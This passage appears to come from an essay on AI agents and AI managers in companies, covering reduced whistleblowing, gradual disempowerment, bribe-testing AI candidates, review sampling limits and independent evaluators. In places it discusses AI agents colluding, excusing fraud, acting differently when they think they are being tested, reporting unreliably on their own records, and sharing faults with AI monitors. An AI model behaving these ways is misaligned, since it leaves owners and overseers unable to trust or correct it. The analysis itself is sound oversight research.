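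Suppose a fraud needs the help of 50 employees, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If AI agents do most of the work and only five people have to know, that chance falls to about 10 per cent. The law also deters less when detection is less likely. In the earlier example, if the chance of detection fell from 20 to 10 per cent, the loss needed to deter the company would double to $100 million.

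People are not a reliable check. Coen's soldiers carried out the conquest of the Banda Islands, and armed guards kept Yukos's minority shareholders out of shareholder meetings.

AI agents could report wrongdoing too, but if one copy of a model misses or excuses a fraud, the other copies probably will as well. Each agent may also leave a problem for another to handle, as Skyfall's agents did with a website update. Kolt warns that agents working together may collude.

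Owners could try to restore part of this check by making one agent, built on a different model, responsible for reporting problems. But a dishonest owner will not want such an agent, and could leave it out more easily than they could have hired 50 people with no conscience.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, applies a similar argument to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures have remained aligned with human interests only because they need people to take part. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content.

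As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most tasks, companies and governments that keep employing people will fall behind those that don't. Institutions could then keep growing without making people better off. Kulveit and his co-authors expect the effects to reinforce one another, since economic power shapes politics and culture. People might permanently lose their influence even if no AI plans to take it.

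*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the argument assumes, without much support, that institutions serve people fairly well now. The history of companies partly supports this objection. The English East India Company needed tax revenue from the people of Bengal and kept collecting it during a famine. The Dutch company enslaved the workers it needed for its nutmeg plantations. Being needed protects people who can safely refuse to cooperate, and many of the people these companies ruled could not.

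*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work has lost its value, but questions why the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would also lose control if their AIs do what they want. Power would then be concentrated in a few people instead of everyone losing it, though for most people the difference might be small.

In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant says they have very little idea what the companies they have invested in are doing, and suspects that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in theirs. The reply is that companies still mostly act in their shareholders' interests, and that people are happy to buy shares. That is a good answer where courts, auditors and employees keep managers fairly honest, but Russian shareholders in the 1990s knew just as little about their companies and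 lost almost everything to insiders.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people lose influence. If the institutions that pay for AI research were decaying, progress might slow too.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) is right that people are protected when others need their work, but it probably overstates how much of people's welfare has depended on this. Its argument applies best to workers and citizens who can strike, resign or vote, and who would lose bargaining power if nobody needed their work.

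### The case for AI managers

Owners would also gain powers over an AI that they have never had over a human manager. An AI can record everything it does, and Kolt thinks this may make its actions more transparent than a person's. The directors of the Dutch East India Company delayed an audit by reporting that documents were missing. An AI manager could not do this if the owners kept its records on a system it could not alter.

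Owners can also test an AI before they appoint it, by repeatedly offering it bribes. If it would accept a bribe in 1 per cent of cases, 300 trials have a 95 per cent chance of exposing this at least once. A human candidate would realise they were being tested long before the trials were finished. The test is useful only if the AI behaves the same way when it thinks the money is real.

Owners who find a good AI manager can run copies of it in every branch, whereas the East India Company had to find a trustworthy person for each trading post. If a new version turns out badly, the owners can go back to the previous one.

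An AI manager also need not want wealth or status. Marris's managers pursued growth because their salaries and prestige depended on it, and Jensen's oil companies kept drilling because executives preferred to keep spare cash rather than pay it out. An AI instructed to pay out any money it could not invest profitably might do so. Rhee's *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2025) argues that AIs would create more value as managers than as tools. Rhee would still let them manage only private firms that are not corporations, because a failure at a corporation could do wider damage.

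Some company lawyers conclude that the conflict between owners and managers will fade, and that the main question will be what goal to give the AI. The law can require human directors to act in the company's best interests and leave them to work out what that means. Software may need more exact instructions about how far ahead to look and what to do when goals conflict. An insurer that told its AI to raise this year's profit might find it rejecting valid claims.

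Somebody still has to write those instructions, choose the supplier and decide which tests to run. In a company with thousands of shareholders, that will be the board or the executives, whose interests may differ from the shareholders'. The company law professors Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche warn that overconfidence in technology may make such conflicts worse. The optimistic case is strongest for a small firm with one attentive owner.

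### Records that nobody has time to read

Even an attentive owner may depend on the AI for information. The East India Company's directors waited months for letters from the people they were trying to supervise. An owner who asks an AI manager to summarise its own records gets an answer immediately but has the same reason to doubt it.

Reading every record soon becomes impossible. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each. In eight hours the reviewer can check 96, or about 1 per cent. This is enough to find a mistake that the AI makes constantly, but the reviewer has a 99 per cent chance of missing a single disastrous decision that day. Requiring approval for the largest decisions helps, although an AI can also lose a great deal of money through thousands of small ones.

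*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists oversight that cannot keep up among the main dangers. It also shows how a company's control shrinks when its agents deal with outsiders. A company can govern every agent in its own claims department, but on a platform shared with other companies it depends on common rules, and on the open internet there may be no authority over the agents it meets.

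Owners could use a second AI to check the first. Kolt considers this promising but potentially dangerous, because the second may fail in the same ways as the first. Only a few companies supply the most capable models, so an AI manager, its replacement and its auditor could all share a fault. Buying them from different suppliers would reduce this risk, but models trained on similar data with similar methods may still make similar mistakes.

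Outsiders with direct access can supply more independent information. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like its own employees have. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI described in November its agreements with four such groups, including METR. The groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

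A firm's owners could not learn from such tests how its own AI was behaving. They would need someone with access to the firm's records. The tests are also voluntary. METR needs a developer's permission to examine a model before its release, unlike bank examiners, who have a legal right to enter a bank.
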